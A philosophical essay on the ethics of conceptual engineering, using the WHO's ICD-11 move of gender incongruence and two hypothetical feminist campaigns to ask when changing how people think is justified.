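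A Ministry of Conceptual Engineering that could quickly get everyone to use whichever concepts it chose would be dangerous. Its first minister might choose well, but a later one could use the same power to serve a ruling party. Shklar's concern is with differences in power and not only with the state, so it covers private organisations too. This argument is separate from the democratic worry about engineered consent, because it would apply even if the ministry never changed the concept of legitimacy.

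Some existing concepts are oppressive, so making change difficult may seem to protect the oppressors. Queloz and Bieber reply that the people who benefit from such concepts tend to be powerful already, and are therefore well placed to take over any new means of control. This prediction is plausible but less convincing for a small body with one temporary task. Queloz and Bieber don't claim that the danger always outweighs the benefits. A society might accept slightly more control over concepts for a good enough reason, even though this would make it slightly less liberal.

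Nimtz objects that Queloz and Bieber consider only control from the top, and so haven't shown that every effective method conflicts with liberal democracy. This is a fair criticism of their more general statements, but Queloz and Bieber also say that conceptual change should require persuasion, which Nimtz's preferred procedure is supposed to use. Their argument counts more clearly against the dark version, since people who have gained the power to shame anyone who disobeys them can later use it to enforce other rules.

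For professions such as medicine and law, where Queloz and Bieber accept central control over technical terms, they recommend three checks on the bodies in charge:

1. Their power should be limited to a particular domain.
2. They should openly declare that they are changing a concept, and ideally give their reasons.
3. They should be accountable, for example because members can vote out leaders who misuse their power.

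The first check supports the third. If a body controls only medical terms, people outside medicine can still criticise it in words it doesn't control.

### Moving gender incongruence out of the mental disorders chapter

The World Health Organization's classification of diseases, the ICD, shows how these checks work. Its tenth revision, ICD-10, listed "transsexualism" and "gender identity disorder of childhood" among mental and behavioural disorders. The eleventh, ICD-11, replaced them with two categories of "gender incongruence", one for children and one for adolescents and adults, and put both in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health. In *Mental, behavioral and neurodevelopmental disorders in the ICD-11*, the psychologist Peggy Cohen-Kettenis writes that the new name refers to a mismatch between a person's experienced gender and the sex usually assigned at birth.

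The change was partly meant to affect how people think. Medical Xpress (2019) reported that the organisation expected it to help transgender people gain social acceptance while preserving their access to health care. Preserving that access was also the reason for keeping a diagnosis at all, according to *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses*.

A working group on sexual disorders and sexual health recommended the new names and the move, according to *What is the ICD and what is it needed for?*, a page from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb). ICD users could also suggest changes on an online platform, for advisory groups to review.

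Researchers tested the proposed categories in an online survey of 628 people, almost all in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The participants included 522 transgender people or their partners and relatives, 89 health care providers, and 17 people who belonged to both groups. *Gender Incongruence of Adolescence and Adulthood* reports that most participants thought "gender incongruence" was an improvement on "transsexualism". Many wanted the diagnosis in a separate chapter on sexual and gender-related health, or recorded under a code for matters other than diseases, and only a few wanted to remove it from the ICD.

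Opinion about the category for children was more divided. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* found that 42.9% of the transgender group thought that if the diagnosis left the mental health chapter, it should leave the ICD altogether, while 33.6% thought it should stay in the ICD. The World Health Organization moved it out of the mental health chapter but kept it in the ICD.

The organisation's member states made the final decision, adopting ICD-11 at the World Health Assembly in May 2019. It took effect in January 2022. C-Fam, a conservative campaign group, reported that a spokeswoman acknowledged transgender advocacy as a factor but said the decision rested on scientific evidence.

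The process did well on transparency, because the organisation announced what it was changing and why. It did less well at staying within a limited domain. GATE, an international transgender advocacy organisation, points out that countries also use ICD codes to decide on legal gender recognition and health care coverage. Accountability was indirect, since neither doctors nor transgender people can vote out the officials who manage the classification, but they can lobby their governments and propose further changes. GATE planned to use the updating process to seek a replacement for the term "gender incongruence". Iranti, a South African advocacy group, accepted ICD-11 only as a transitional version.

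The survey was better at consulting the people the diagnosis describes than the people whose thinking it was likely to change. Doctors use the classification every day, but only 106 participants (17%) were health care providers. Unlike the general public, however, doctors had arguably accepted the revision procedure, and they can still disagree with the new classification while using its codes. The organisation told the public openly about the change and had no means of making them think differently, so it took very little control over them.

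The transgender respondents who wanted to drop the category for children have a different complaint. Theirs was the most common answer in their group, but the organisation decided against it. However, a third of the group disagreed, and removing the diagnosis might have made it harder for some children to get care. An organisation that considers people's answers and decides against them for a reason like this hasn't ignored them, although those who lost could reasonably expect to hear the reason.

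GATE (2018) welcomed the organisation's decision to move the diagnoses but objected to its explanation that the move would reduce the stigma of being classed as mentally disordered. GATE argued that this explanation treats stigma against mental illness as natural and overlooks transgender people who do have mental disorders. Pollock's argument explains why the stated reason matters even if everyone adopts the new classification. A doctor who concludes that transgender people deserve respect because they aren't mentally ill would be using the right category, but could still look down on a transgender patient with depression.

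## Weighing the reasons in two projects

The World Health Organization took little control over how the public thinks, so it needed little justification. Activists who want to change how a whole culture thinks usually need more. Kitsik imagines two campaigns by such activists, and finds the first plausibly justified and the second less so. Both campaigns have feminist aims and put pressure on people who haven't heard the arguments, so the difference between the verdicts must depend on other details.

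### Discouraging rape metaphors

People criticise many metaphors on political grounds. Jewish groups condemn Holocaust imagery, for example, and mental health organisations object to metaphors about psychosis. *The Ethics of Metaphor* (Fraser 2018) develops a model for making sense of such criticism. One of Fraser's examples is "Germany is raping Brazil!", said of a football match.

As Kitsik explains the argument, the metaphor changes how accessible inferences are, meaning how little mental effort they take, and whether they are socially licensed, meaning that people generally regard them as legitimate. It makes the thoughts that a rape victim was humiliated or should have fought harder more accessible and better licensed, and the thought that she suffered a serious injustice less so. The comparison with football explains this pattern, because a team that loses heavily has been humiliated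 and probably should have defended better, but nobody has wronged it.

An inference can be accessible without being licensed. A fan might find it easy to think that a victim should have fought harder, but keep quiet because his friends would object. If they all laugh at the metaphor, he has less reason to keep quiet.

In Kitsik's first campaign, some of Fraser's readers join forces against such metaphors. They publish newspaper articles and blog posts, but also unfriend people who use the metaphors and penalise them informally in other ways. They recruit influencers and try to persuade newspaper and journal editors to cut the metaphors. They know their arguments won't convince many of the people they target, and won't even reach most of them.

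Outside sport, some people have also rejected objections to rape metaphors. A column in the South African newspaper *Business Day* compared a bill on business licences to gang rape. When the columnist Ivo Vegter defended the comparison, the journalist Rebecca Davis (2013), in *First they came for my rape metaphors…*, replied that it was offensive. The Conversation's *Political satire has a rape problem* describes a dispute about the cartoonist Zapiro, who portrayed attempts to keep a corruption case against Jacob Zuma out of court as the rape of the justice system. Zapiro answered that the cartoon was obviously metaphorical and didn't show the abuse of a real woman. The article objects that it exploited the experience of a woman who had accused Zuma of rape, though a court acquitted him.

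Unlike the football metaphor, these political metaphors condemn a bill or a politician only if the audience already thinks that rape is a grave injustice, so it is less clear that they make it harder to think of rape that way. Critics can still say that the metaphors belittle rape or use a victim's suffering to make someone else's point. But activists can't justify a campaign against them just by repeating what Fraser says about the football metaphor.

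### Redefining "man" and "woman"

Haslanger (2000), in *Gender and Race*, asks which concepts of gender would be most useful in fighting injustice, and doesn't try to capture what people already mean. In the shorter version of her definition, someone is a woman if and only if:

1. society systematically subordinates them in some respect, such as economically, politically, legally or socially
2. they are a target for this treatment because of bodily features, real or imagined, that people take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction

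A man is someone whom society systematically privileges because of features that people take as evidence of a male's role. A fuller version of this definition has three conditions. People must see the person as having these features regularly and for the most part. The society's dominant ideology must treat the features as a reason for the person to occupy a position that is in fact subordinate or privileged. Meeting the first two conditions must contribute to how society treats the person.

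A rich woman can still count as a woman on this definition, because she may be worse off than men in some other respect. But a female whom nobody subordinated because of her sex wouldn't count as a woman, although Haslanger doubts there are many such people. Haslanger accepts that feminists should work towards a day when there are females but no women.

On one interpretation that Kitsik considers, using "man" and "woman" with the meanings Haslanger proposes would draw people's attention to many forms of gender inequality and so motivate them to act. Haslanger wrote that she was asking us to understand ourselves and others as "deeply molded by injustice".

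Jenkins (2016), in *Amelioration and Inclusion*, objects that the definition excludes many trans women. Jenkins describes four situations that a trans woman might be in:

1. She doesn't present as a woman, and people see her as a man.
2. She presents as a woman, but people see her as a man who is pretending.
3. People accept her as a woman because they think she has female bodily features.
4. People accept her as a woman whatever they think about her body, as often happens in trans communities.

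Haslanger's definition counts her as a woman only if she is in the third situation most of the time and suffers some subordination because of it. In the fourth situation, people might subordinate her because they regard her as a woman, but she still wouldn't count as one.

Jenkins therefore proposes two equally important concepts. Being classed as a woman roughly follows Haslanger's definition, while having a female gender identity depends on how someone understands herself. Feminists need the first to explain why an employer who assumes an applicant will become pregnant might turn her down. They need the second to explain why someone who has absorbed negative stereotypes about women might not apply for a promotion. Jenkins would keep the word "woman" for gender identity, at least while trans people are not respected, because using it for Haslanger's concept would further marginalize trans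 women within feminism.

Jenkins takes it as a premise that trans women are women, so the objection won't persuade people who deny this. But they can have their own reasons to resist Haslanger's definition. A woman who thinks that being a woman is a matter of biology, and who is proud to be a woman, may not want the word "woman" to define her by her subordination. People who share Jenkins's concern about inclusion also disagree about the solution. Kirk-Giannini argues that accounts based on identity exclude some people too, and proposes that people's gender depends on their gender identity if they have one, and otherwise on their social position.

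Haslanger offered her definitions as resources for people to use judiciously, and said she would use other words "if someone else is determined to have those terms". She never proposed the campaign that Kitsik imagines. She also asked whether it was disingenuous to take over words because they frame how people think of themselves, and then use them for concepts that play no part in that thinking. She quoted the writer Trey Ellis, who resented others deciding what to call him "at a cocktail party to which I wasn't even invited".

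The activists in the second campaign show no such hesitation. Like the first group, they combine argument and social pressure, but they also ask dictionary compilers to mention the new definitions and lobby institutions to recommend or require them. They talk as if the words already had their new meanings, and welcome the confusion this causes because they think it makes people reflect. They dismiss objections as conservative backlash, including the objection that the definitions are needlessly confusing.

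### How the campaigns compare

| Question | Discouraging rape metaphors | Revising "man" and "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| How much control would the activists take? | Some, but over only one use of a word, and fans can say "thrashing" instead | A great deal, because they would change two very common words |
| Would the targets benefit? | Yes, if they lost false ideas about rape | Perhaps, if noticing more inequality didn't distract them from other things that matter |
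| Would other people benefit? | Survivors would hear fewer insults, and might face less blame | Possibly, if people who noticed inequality did something about it |
| Have the targets consented? | No | No, and the activists dismiss people who object |
| Do most people have strong reasons to endorse the change? | Very probably, at least in sport | Doubtful, especially for people whose identity it affects |
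| How gentle are the means? | Open argument, informal penalties and requests to editors | The same, plus institutional requirements and deliberate confusion |

Neither group has its targets' consent, so each needs reasons strong enough to outweigh the targets' complaint. Kitsik's main reason for accepting the first campaign is that the ways of thinking it targets are mistaken and harmful beyond reasonable doubt. No reflective person doubts that rape is a serious injustice, whereas someone might doubt whether innateness is a useful concept. The activists therefore run almost no risk of replacing a true belief with a false one.

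The appeal to other people's welfare clearly identifies a harm, but the evidence that the campaign would reduce it is incomplete. Kitsik thinks it very plausible that the metaphors perpetuate mistaken thinking, which causes victims further suffering and could contribute to failures to deter rape. But Kitsik cites no experiment showing that people think differently about rape when they stop using the metaphors. Kitsik also says the activists need to do more than argue, because ingrained misogyny is very difficult to change by argument. That is probably true, but ingrained attitudes might also survive the loss of a metaphor.

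Another of Kitsik's reasons doesn't depend on changing anyone's attitudes. Rape metaphors often distress and insult victims, so a survivor watching football in a pub benefits as soon as the people around her stop using them. This is a reason to change what fans say, not what they think. But the first group's pressure works mainly on what people say, and fans can easily choose another word. This reason and the near-certainty that the targeted thoughts are false are enough to justify a mild campaign, even if it had little effect on people's thinking.

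Kitsik also finds it somewhat plausible that the second campaign would help bring about gender equality. But the activists are directing attention to one important concern among others, not correcting a clearly false belief, so there is more room for reasonable disagreement. People use the words "man" and "woman" when they describe a grandmother, buy shoes or talk about a novel, and someone can care a great deal about inequality without wanting to be reminded of it every time. As Kitsik notes, others may think it is more valuable to emphasise gender identity than oppression.

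The change could also have effects the activists don't want. People who accept the new definition but keep drawing old inferences might go on calling all females women, and then assume that each of them must be subordinate because the definition requires it. Jenkins raises the more serious objection that the change might harm trans women, who are among those gender equality is supposed to help. The activists have to subtract this harm from the benefit to some women.

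Smyth says that requiring engineers to have authority doesn't make engineering gender concepts illegitimate. But as with the redefinition of "Black", many people's reasons for resisting Haslanger's definitions don't depend on bias or factual mistakes. Activists who dismiss every objection as backlash can't find out which objections do depend on them.

Kitsik also criticises the second group for relying less on persuasion and more on institutional power and social penalties. The first group also penalises people and approaches editors, so the difference is one of degree. But an editor who agrees to cut a metaphor has heard and accepted the argument, while an employee whose employer requires the new definitions has to use them whether or not anyone has explained them.

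Kitsik doesn't think any single feature decides between the two campaigns, and allows that some people might find the second justified too if it contributed significantly to gender equality.

### Changing one feature at a time

Suppose the first group worked in secret, getting influencers to avoid the metaphor without saying why and editors to cut it from articles without telling the writers. Their project would then no longer be justified. The activists were justified in going beyond argument because they couldn't reach or convince everyone, but that is no reason to hide the argument from people who would listen. Secrecy would also prevent critics from pointing out the mistake if the activists were wrong about the metaphor's effects.

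Harsher penalties would reverse the verdict for private remarks. Losing his job would be a severe penalty for a fan who shouted something at his television, given that nobody has measured how much his remark contributes to victim-blaming. A television commentator is different, because many survivors may be listening and a broadcaster can reasonably ask him to choose other words.

If researchers found that the metaphor had no effect on how people think about rape, the activists would have much less reason to care whether people used it among friends who didn't mind. They could still ask fans not to use it where survivors might hear it.

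Which metaphor the activists oppose also matters. People who say that Germany is "slaughtering" Brazil don't seem any more likely to blame murder victims. Unless someone showed otherwise, activists campaigning against that metaphor would have no false belief to correct.

The second campaign would become acceptable if the activists openly consulted people. They could publish the definitions, explain how they are meant to direct attention, and invite people to try them for a week and see what they notice. If people could refuse without penalty, they would have almost no complaint about their sovereignty. Jenkins's objection would still be a reason to reject the definitions, but people could consider it and decide for themselves.

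Choosing different words would help less if the activists kept the same methods. Jenkins suggests using "being classed as a woman" for Haslanger's concept, which would leave people free to call themselves women as they do now. But employees could still complain if their employer tried to control what they noticed by making them use this phrase.

Jenkins describes a better way to use both concepts, drawn from helping to organise a Reclaim the Night march, a protest against violence towards women. The organisers invited everyone who defined themselves as a woman, as well as people who didn't but who experienced discrimination because others perceived them as female. The invitation drew attention to how society classes people, and it did so without redefining "woman" for anybody.

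Strong evidence of benefit would make the second campaign harder to reject. Suppose employers who adopted Haslanger's definitions closed a third of their pay gap within two years, while those who only explained the gap to their staff closed none. An employer might then be justified in requiring managers to use the definitions in pay reviews, where the purpose is to notice inequality. But evidence about pay wouldn't justify imposing the definitions on everyday conversation, or ignoring people who object.

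### Can weighing excuse anything?

Kitsik concludes that we have to consider each project's specific aims, means and social context. An engineer could exploit this by calling the harm obvious and the objections prejudiced whenever they like the cause, and they might do so sincerely. Smyth warns against approaching social problems with a "managerial mindset", having decided in advance to ignore people's rights. Denis Kazankov raises a more general difficulty, arguing that comparative reasoning is very unlikely to settle conflicts between epistemic and moral reasons about concepts.

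However, part of the judgement doesn't depend on comparing reasons. An engineer can't claim consent that nobody gave, or count a benefit that open persuasion would have achieved anyway. Other people can check whether the activists have disclosed what they are doing and whether they have evidence that the change helps anyone.

Engineers can also test their methods by imagining them used for a cause they dislike. Suppose a religious group wants "marriage" to mean a lifelong union for raising children, because it thinks this would make parents more committed. It lobbies schools to require the definition, talks as if everyone already accepted it, and dismisses critics as decadent. The second group of activists would probably object to these methods. If so, they need to identify a relevant difference between the religious group's campaign and their own, other than their confidence that they are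 right, since the religious group is confident too.

The first group's methods pass this test more easily. If the religious group wrote articles asking football fans not to swear by Jesus, and unfriended some who continued, most people would think it was within its rights.

Some answers will remain uncertain even after an honest attempt to check them. The engineer should then choose a means that leaves people more control, unless delay would do serious harm. If the proposal is good, this may only slow the change, whereas if the engineer goes ahead and is wrong, people may never get the chance to refuse. Under this rule, someone who couldn't decide about the second campaign would consult people about it. The rule won't stop anyone determined to deceive themselves, but they can't use the difficulty of weighing reasons as an excuse.

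### What engineers still owe the people they override

Kitsik asks whether a project is justified despite its targets' complaint, but doesn't say what its engineers owe those people afterwards. We can infer an answer from the idea that a reason still counts when it is outweighed. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to help at a road accident still owes the friend an explanation. By the same reasoning, engineers who justifiably override people owe them at least disclosure, a hearing for those who object, and a readiness to reverse the change.

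Disclosure means telling people what the engineers did, why they did it, and how they expected it to affect people's thinking. The activists against rape metaphors could publish this on a website and ask the influencers to link to it. A fan who has already changed how he talks could then find out what influenced him and decide whether he agrees. Engineers should normally disclose a project before it begins. If they have a strong reason to wait, as they might in an emergency, they should explain it afterwards.

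Objectors should also get a hearing that could change the outcome. The activists don't have to debate every abusive reply, but they should answer someone like Vegter who argues that a political metaphor is acceptable. They might decide to limit the campaign to sport. A survivor could also object that articles repeatedly quoting the metaphor distress her more than the occasional remark in a pub. She is one of the people the campaign is meant to help, so the activists would have a particularly strong reason to change how they write.

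Engineers who never disclose a project, or who refuse to hear objections, may still have been right to override people in the first place. You can be right to stop at the accident even if you should have called your friend later. But if the engineers plan from the start to ignore objections, as the second group apparently does, that plan is part of their means and counts against the project itself.

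Conceptual changes are difficult to reverse, because engineers can't simply restore people's old associations. They can stop the pressure, admit their mistake as publicly as they made their case, and apologise to people they shunned. They may not be able to undo much more, so they should look for signs of failure early. The activists against rape metaphors could start in some randomly chosen cities a year before the others, and then ask fans in both groups of cities whether rape victims should have fought harder. If the answers were the same, the activists should stop claiming that the campaign changes how people think about rape, and only ask fans not to insult survivors.
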